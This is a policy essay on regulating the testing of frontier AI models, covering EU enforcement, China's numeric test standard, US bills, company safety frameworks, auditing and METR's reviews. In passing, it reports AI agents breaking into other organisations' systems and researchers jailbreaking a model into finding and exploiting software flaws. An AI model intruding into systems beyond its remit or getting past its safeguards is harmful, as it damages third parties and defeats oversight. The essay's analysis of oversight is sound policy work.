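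A reference to the state of the art stays current, at least in theory, because developers must adopt better methods as they appear. Signatories must also review their own frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate.

The plan for updating the Code itself is less definite. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came with recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the Code, but the final safety chapter has no section on this. The Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews as appropriate, particularly as technical standards emerge, but sets no timetable. Parliament and the Council would not have to vote on a new version, but developers would have to sign it, so the Office could not simply impose stricter terms.

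### What enforcement has shown so far

The testing duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to more than 30 companies according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a spokesman reminded developers that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen,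 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. It asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Officials can spot missing documents more easily than bad tests, but the companies could have declined to answer if the law had only encouraged good testing.

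Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face was in an internal test. Signatories of the Code have promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, so the voluntary Code may cover internal tests that the binding Act does not.

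The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR's review of Anthropic this autumn took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. At that rate, 36 people could complete nearly 70 such reviews a year if they did nothing else. They will have many other duties, and few of them can match METR's experience. Still, only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so the unit's skill and access probably matter more than its size.

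The enforcement made public so far consists of questions and warnings. Nobody outside the Commission yet knows how bad a test must be for officials to decide it falls short of the state of the art.

### China's numbers

Chinese regulators have prescribed testing in much more detail. They began with principles in the Interim Measures of 2023, which require providers of generative AI to respect "core socialist values", prevent discrimination and protect other people's rights. A service that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the technical documents that followed support the Measures with more specific and practical requirements.

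One of these was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The committee released a draft in October 2023, two months after the Measures took effect, and the final text in February 2024. By May, it had drafted a national standard to replace TC260-003. The government issued that standard on 25 April 2025 as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, and it took effect that November.

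The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include breaches of copyright, invasions of privacy and inaccurate medical information. An appendix then describes how to test for them:

| Part of the test | Minimum number of questions | Sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
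| Questions that might draw a harmful answer | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The questions must cover every language and medium that the service supports. Each of the 17 political and discrimination risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 risks needs at least 20. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and testers choose how to distribute the remaining 870. They must update all three sets at least once a month.

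The standard also sets numerical requirements for training data. A provider must sample a source before using it, and may not use it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Later, someone must check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data by hand, and 96 per cent must be acceptable.

The numbers have limited legal force. The T in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the appendix with the test methods is "for reference", although the 90 per cent pass rate also appears in the main text. But the standard exists to support registration, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has a strong reason to meet it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies update their models quickly.

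### How did China write them so quickly?

The committee turned its first draft into a usable document in about four months, while Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline for the AI Act. It could leave some details for later because TC260-003 could be used while the national standard went through a slower procedure. The national standard took effect 25 months after the first draft, which is not especially fast.

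Companies that would have to run the tests, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped write the final standard alongside universities and government bodies. The companies' involvement presumably made the tests practical, but may also have kept them easy.

The main numbers hardly changed in that time. TC260-003 already had the 2,000 questions, the samples of 1,000 and the 90 per cent pass rate. The final national standard mostly added detail, for example on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. The committee fixed the size of the question sets but kept some flexibility by requiring testers to update the questions every month, so leaked questions can soon be replaced.

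### Do China's tests measure what matters?

China's tests measure much of what its government wants to control. A regulator can define a forbidden political statement, collect examples and check whether a chatbot produces one. The forbidden categories also change more slowly than a frontier model's abilities, so detailed rules about them stay useful for longer. The limit on refusals is useful too, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score. No other text in the first table sets such a limit. But many of the questions a model must answer are about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the limit also stops a company from avoiding trouble by keeping its model silent on politics.

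The standard is a poor test for catastrophic risks. Its list does not mention help with biological weapons, cyberattacks by the model or loss of control. A bomb recipe could count as prohibited content, but the test does not measure how much a model's advice would help somebody build the bomb. The test also covers only what a model writes, so it can miss an agent that breaks into a computer without writing anything objectionable. A separate governance framework from the same Chinese committee does discuss weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance and sets no pass rates.

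A pass rate also suits some harms better than others. If a model makes an offensive remark in one answer out of twenty, most users will survive it. Suppose, though, that it answers 5 per cent of requests for help with a pathogen, which is the most that the refusal test allows. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance, somebody who rewords the request *n* times succeeds at least once with this probability:

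P = 1 − 0.95^*n*

With 14 attempts, the chance is above one half, and with 45 it is about 90 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse one request every time and reliably answer another. But a persistent attacker would look for a request that works, and an average over 300 questions does not show whether such a request exists.

With 1,000 questions, a measured rate of 90 per cent is accurate to within about two percentage points, so a clearly worse model would rarely pass by luck. But the figure applies only to questions like those in the set, and live attackers may do better, as they did in Anthropic's 2022 exercise. A provider that builds its own question set also has a reason not to make it too hard.

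China's experience suggests that a state can prescribe at least some tests. Within a year of the first regulation, a committee wrote detailed tests and specified how to keep them up to date. Like the doubtful clauses of the imaginary 2023 rule, they set a minimum number of questions and a pass mark. These requirements work reasonably well here because the standard mostly covers offensive or forbidden text, which testers can recognise when they see it.

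### Bills in Congress

No American federal law requires developers to test frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing such agreements in 2026, according to CSIS. The executive order of June 2026 kept the government's early access to models voluntary.

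The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. It would divide developers into three groups:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year.
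- The very largest, probably about five companies, would in addition have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

The bill does not prescribe test methods. Its use of verification organisations resembles Gillian Hadfield's proposal that governments certify the testers and leave the tests to them. If one of these organisations found signs of an imminent catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to alert the government. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for 45 days. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

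SB 53 and the RAISE Act give officials no comparable power to stop a model. The bill would also replace these state laws' existing rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with an untried federal scheme. The bill gives the new official in charge no power to demand documents and provides no money, so the government would depend heavily on what auditors and developers chose to pass on.

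Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a different bill on 24 September. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A permanent board could build expertise and revise its requirements, which a statute cannot do by itself.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

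## Does it work to let companies decide what good testing is?

California already has roughly the arrangement the pacing argument supports. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework and requires the developer to follow it. Companies had been writing frameworks voluntarily for about two years before the law, so there is a record of how they use this freedom.

### The case for trusting developers

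John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The laws the report covers, from California, New York and Illinois, still hold developers to the safety commitments they publish.

Developers also know best how they trained a model, which tools bring out its abilities and how earlier versions failed. When OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in July 2026, the company built new tests from the failures without waiting for a rule change.

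Companies also sometimes disclose more than the law requires. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's 186-page report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. It also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and its best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to be informative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of such reports at first but was won over because Anthropic revealed alarming things it could have kept quiet.

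Some people would rely on voluntary promises alone. In October 2026 the White House and several leading companies released a non-binding Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

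### How companies have revised their frameworks

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By the end of February 2026, the three companies had issued at least seven numbered revisions. The last column of the table is a judgement that people who weigh the changes differently could dispute.

| Date | Framework | Main changes | Direction |
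|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Promised to seek outside experts' input. Allowed up to six months between some rounds of testing instead of three. | Mixed |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2 | Recommended security levels for dangerous models. Said its adoption of the measures might depend on what other companies did. | Mixed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Added a threshold for help with weapons programmes and split the one for automated research. | Tighter |
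| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Added research on models that hide their abilities. Stopped tracking persuasion, and allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Stopped requiring its next level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders. | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3 | Added harmful manipulation as a risk and extended safety reviews to some internal uses. | Tighter |
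| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Added regular risk reports. Dropped its promise not to train more dangerous models until adequate safeguards were ready. | Mixed |

Companies can clearly revise a framework much faster than a legislature can revise a statute, but they can loosen it just as fast. Anthropic relaxed its security requirement about a week before releasing the first model the requirement covered. A company should probably correct a promise it finds impractical, but a sceptic will notice that this promise became impractical just as keeping it was about to become a burden.

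The change in version 3.0 was larger. Anthropic had originally promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. It now argued that if one company stopped alone, less careful companies might take the lead. That is a serious argument, and also a good reason to want a law that binds every company, because no single company can solve the problem with a better framework.

Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI regulation. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. The paper's summary leaves out the revisions that added commitments, but it is right that nobody outside the companies had to approve those that removed commitments.

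State law has changed this only a little. In Illinois, for example, a large developer will have to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it, but it won't need anyone to accept the justification.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone do serious damage by hacking.

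Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at this level. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. If the accusation was right, OpenAI also broke SB 53.

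OpenAI replied that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in testing, and the company's own experts agreed. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on substitute tests until it could develop better ones.

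Critics rejected both OpenAI's reading of the documents and its evidence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

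Whoever is right about the wording, OpenAI wrote the promise, interpreted it, and chose the tests that determined whether it applied. A court could reject OpenAI's interpretation, but it would find the tests harder to reject because SB 53 has no definition of autonomy that a judge could use instead.

The dispute is partly a success for SB 53. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework and its safety report, and the company had to defend itself in public. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called a possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its own choice, change it when necessary, and not violate it or lie about it.

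Making a framework binding gives a company a reason to write it vaguely. A violation is much easier to prove if the developer promised four weeks of testing by three named outside groups than if it promised "appropriate" testing, and the penalty can reach $1 million. A lawyer advising a company would see this incentive, but there is no direct evidence yet that companies have rewritten their frameworks because of it.

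### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor mattered because Anthropic's own policy includes it in the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet the threshold, the company must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research by AI must also be a plausible cause.

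According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

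Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its estimate. But most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would imagine a number well below 1.97, and would not learn that the company thought it might already have passed 2. METR therefore found that the report understated the acceleration.

Three months later, in early November, Anthropic changed its wording and said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

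METR had warned Anthropic about a related weakness in the spring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the company's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The review process worked quite well, though. METR published two reviews, one of the report as it stood in April and another that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Outside criticism could therefore improve the report.

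Most of this record concerns Anthropic because it lets outsiders see more than most companies do. A developer that published less, or let in no outside reviewers, would give critics less to criticise.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 52 per cent by adopting the best practices already in the other frameworks, so the immaturity of the science can't fully explain the low scores.

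The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. The experts grade each area separately, using dozens of indicators that include frameworks, test results and information-sharing. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D-. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies were testing for severe risks, but that their tests covered few risks and had weak validity, and that external reviews were "far from independent".

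Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. This is some evidence that even undemanding laws push companies to write more down. But the index said the frameworks still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The institute also wanted Anthropic to reverse changes it had made in version 3.0 of its framework.

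These grades depend on what the graders value, and the institute has long wanted AI companies to slow down. They also mainly measure what companies have published, so a careful company that publishes little could get a low grade. But the two organisations used different methods, and both found large gaps even at the best companies.

Frameworks are also hard to compare. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies share many broad elements but differ substantially in approach. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most others, while NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular areas of use instead of concentrating on catastrophes. If two companies each report following their own framework, a customer learns very little about which model was tested better.

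### When the penalty comes after the disaster

In 2024, Anthropic proposed judging companies' safety plans mainly after a catastrophe, relying on fear of lawsuits to make companies do good testing beforehand. Critics objected that this fear is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose better testing would lower the chance of a catastrophe by *d*. The catastrophe would do damage *H*, and the company has assets *A*. The most it is worth spending on the testing is:

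for society: *d* × *H*

for the company: *d* × (*H* or *A*, whichever is smaller)

If a disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage, the company responsible is worth $50 billion, and better testing would lower the chance of disaster by one in a thousand, society should be willing to spend up to $1 billion on that testing. A company that considered only its legal liability would spend at most $50 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. It would reject a $200 million testing programme, even though the programme would prevent $1 billion in expected damage. Managers have other reasons to avoid mass casualties, but the law exists largely for companies where those reasons are too weak.

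Supporters of liability reply that legislators could require developers to insure against very large claims, and that insurers would then insist on good testing. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases if the same carelessness could easily have caused an uninsurable disaster. Under the proposal in Anthropic's letter, the state could also act before any harm occurred if a developer created an imminent catastrophic risk.

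Whether lawsuits can improve testing depends largely on whether smaller accidents come first. If AI causes several billion-dollar accidents before anything worse, companies can pay for them, courts can explain what careful testing involves, and everyone can learn from them. But a lawsuit is useless if the first serious accident is an engineered pandemic. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that there may be warnings, but it did so little damage that ordinary compensation would have cost OpenAI very little.

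All of the replies still require someone to judge the tests. An insurer has to tell a careful developer from a careless one to set the premium, and officials can hardly act on an imminent risk unless someone has looked for it competently.

### What an auditor in Illinois will check

If companies' own accounts are unreliable, the obvious remedy is to have somebody else check them. Illinois is the first American state to require this of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, set out its audit duty:

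- From January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent third party once a year.
- The auditor must be demonstrably competent, including in the safety of frontier models, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".
- It must check whether the developer has complied with the act and assess the internal controls meant to ensure that it does.
- Its report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.
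- Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The audit requirement may have effects outside Illinois because many frontier developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center points out.

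The act requires developers to write a framework and follow it, so an auditor will spend much of the time comparing what a company did with what it promised. If a company promises a test by outside biologists before every major release, the auditor can ask for the contract, check the dates, read the biologists' report and interview the person who approved the release. These checks would expose a company that had skipped the test or ignored its results, but they would not show whether the biologists had asked the model the right questions or whether one test was enough.

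NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) similarly describes the audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". A company could therefore pass easily with a weak framework and might fail with an ambitious one. An auditor would also have struggled with GPT-5.3-Codex, because the parties disagreed about what the framework meant.

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting standards that the company did not write, and they have had about a century to agree on how to do it. "Generally accepted" standards for auditing the safety of frontier AI do not yet exist. The Illinois auditors will have to borrow from other fields and invent the rest, so auditors will be defining good testing instead of developers, still without an agreed standard.

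In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is cautious about new regulation but thinks it might be practical to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to develop new ones. The obstacle is deciding who sets the criteria and who judges whether a model is safe enough.

California legislators have tried to regulate the auditors. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register helps to identify dishonest auditors, but it doesn't specify what auditors should look for. SB 813, from the same year, proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers, and it offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The licensed bodies would then define good testing.

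### Who should choose and pay the checker?

The best evidence on auditors paid by the firms they audit comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had long hired their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment there with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

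Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The auditing improved because auditors no longer depended on the factory for their next job, not because they had become more skilled.

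AI legislators could copy the random assignment and the central fund quite easily. The repeated measurements would be harder to copy, because the economists could check an auditor's work against a number that anyone with the right equipment could reproduce, whereas two competent red teams can test the same model in good faith and reach different results.

METR avoids the problem of fees by not charging Anthropic, but it depends on the company in another way. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any of it, but did neither.

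Anthropic has since offered better terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would get access like that of employees and would publish its results. It also said that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

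Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic could not take away, and is too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

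Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic, since the company could end the arrangement whenever it wished. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is less convincing after 5 November. On that date, three weeks after getting its new access, METR reported that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration, just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But METR admitted that, because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

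A law could give outside testers a right of access without Anthropic's permission, but it could not quickly produce more people with METR's skills. The field is so small that people keep moving between research, AI companies and government. Ziosi helped write the Carnegie report on SB 53. Since working on it, one co-writer has moved to Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

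Licensed private verifiers, like those in SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act, could grow faster than a government agency and pay higher salaries. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* treats them as one of the two strongest ways to vet models before release. But developers may choose the most lenient verifier. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take a bundle of mortgages to whichever agency promised the best rating. Licensing protects against this only if officials can recognise lenient testing and the government is willing to revoke licences for it.

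Third Way's other mechanism is direct testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes putting independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Government examiners don't need a company's goodwill and don't lose a client when they report problems.

Supervisors can still fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. Politics can also interfere. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to hold back another. ARI describes this as licensing in all but name, and wants clear procedures for such decisions so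 that they don't depend on "political whims".

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) combines the approaches. Government examiners would do most of the checking at first, because a market of competent private verifiers does not yet exist. Accredited verifiers would take on more work later, and in the final phase the government would assign one to each area of risk instead of letting the developer choose. This deals with the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed. The government, rather than the developer or its auditor, would also set binding standards for adequate testing and revise them on a fixed cycle.

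Those standards would be difficult to write. *A Safety and Security Framework* calls for federal agencies to publish, within six months, a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards each level requires. NIST was still revising its draft guidelines on misuse more than fourteen months after President Biden's order. However, examiners could start work before the standards were finished. METR found the gap between Anthropic's public and private reports by reading both, which didn't require an official definition of good testing.

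## Should lawmaking be made faster, or should it wait?

Legislators can change the speed of lawmaking, although people who use the pacing problem to argue for broad law usually treat it as fixed. Legislators can let officials update a law's details, give the law an expiry date, or pay for government testers who can change a test without changing the law. Some scholars would rather leave the gap between law and technology open for a while because they expect legislators to fill it badly.

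### Letting officials change the details

A legislature can put a duty in a statute and let an agency keep the details current. The EU does this with delegated acts. A law names the passages the European Commission may amend or add to, and the Commission writes the new text after consulting experts from the member states. Under the AI Act, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the deadline by another three. If neither objects, the text becomes law without a vote. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

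The Commission can use this power to change the compute threshold for systemic-risk models and to add benchmarks for identifying them, but not to rewrite the testing duty in Article 55. Delegation can also be slow. The EU's procedure for hacking tests on banks, a delegated act, came more than two years after the law that required it.

Arnold and Llerena want US legislators to give agencies a narrow power to change which incidents must be reported. An agency could add events like the Hugging Face break-in and drop kinds of event that officials already understand well. Congress would have to grant a federal agency this power explicitly, because since 2024 the Supreme Court has required federal judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, instead of deferring to the agency's reading.

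### Expiry dates and triggers

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, would mostly leave AI to existing law, but they describe three tools for legislators who insist on a new statute. A sunset clause, which Marchant also listed, sets a date for the law to expire. A sunrise clause delays the law until, for example, the regulator has enough experts to enforce it. A look-back clause requires somebody to check whether the law has worked, using measures legislators chose in advance.

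Sunset clauses can end good laws as well as bad ones. In July 2023, the federal programme for protecting high-risk chemical plants from terrorists expired. The House of Representatives had voted almost unanimously to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Inspectors lost their powers over about 3,200 plants, although nobody had shown that the programme was useless.

The Commission's first version of the Digital Omnibus contained a kind of sunrise clause. The AI Act's high-risk rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which let companies plan. A sunrise clause also gives companies a reason to delay whatever triggers the law, and some of those companies sit on the committees that write the standards.

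In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislators decide now which stricter rules should start automatically if AI reaches certain abilities or has certain effects. For example, a law could restrict access to medical research models more tightly as the models became more powerful. Developers would know in advance what to expect. Several developers already make similar "if-then" promises in their own safety frameworks, but Skladany points out that these carry no penalties and do not bind every company.

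Someone would still have to measure whether AI had reached the trigger. A benchmark named in the law could become useless within months. Even Anthropic and METR disagreed this year about how to describe an acceleration of just under twofold. A trigger would be more reliable if the law also specified who decides whether AI has reached it and gave them access to the developer's data.

### Using AI to write and check rules

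Governments have started using AI to speed up their work. In 2025 the British government tested Consult, a tool that sorts the public's answers to a consultation into themes. It processed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and its results closely matched those of human officials. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and hoped to have a draft ready for White House review within 30 days. OSHA, by comparison, took an average of 54 months to reach a proposal.

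AI can help with the research behind a rule as well as with writing the text, which was never the slow part. With good AI tools, a small staff might complete the hundreds of separate analyses that OSHA's rule on air contaminants lacked. The staff would have to check the analyses carefully, because a single invented study could lead a court to strike down a rule.

Officials could also ask a model to red-team a draft law by inventing a hundred incidents and reporting which ones the draft fails to cover. That might have exposed the gap in California's definition of a critical safety incident.

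Opponents of a rule can use AI as well. In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator received more than 22 million comments on internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make convincing fakes much cheaper, and an agency has to answer the significant points that comments raise. Another difficulty for an AI regulator is that the best drafting tool may come from a company the rule will bind.

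### Government testers

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon set up its own. In 2025 they were renamed the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), respectively. Their staff can change a test from one model to the next without waiting for anyone to amend a rule, and can learn what a sensible rule would need to contain.

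These bodies have had useful access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute, private testers and the company's staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its release. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests.

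Both institutes began without a legal right to demand a model, so they depended on developers' cooperation. They also depend on ministers, who can cut their budgets or change what the institutes look for. After a model is tested, someone must still decide what should happen to it, and in June 2026 the American government made that decision in a hurry.

### The order and the directive of June 2026

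President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other selected partners. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualified. The order expressly ruled out interpreting these provisions as authority for a compulsory licence.

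A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the company received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

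The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to find software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government has not published its evidence.

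If the researchers had found a way past all of Fable's safeguards, a shutdown within hours would have been far more useful than a rule two years later. Working out how serious the problem was took much longer than the shutdown. Anthropic points out that governments and companies have no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. It has proposed one with four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
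- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could somebody else find it?

Government testers could have answered the first question by giving the same task to older models. If Anthropic's tests were right, that answer would have settled the matter. The government had the power to act that evening, but it had no agreed way to decide whether it should.

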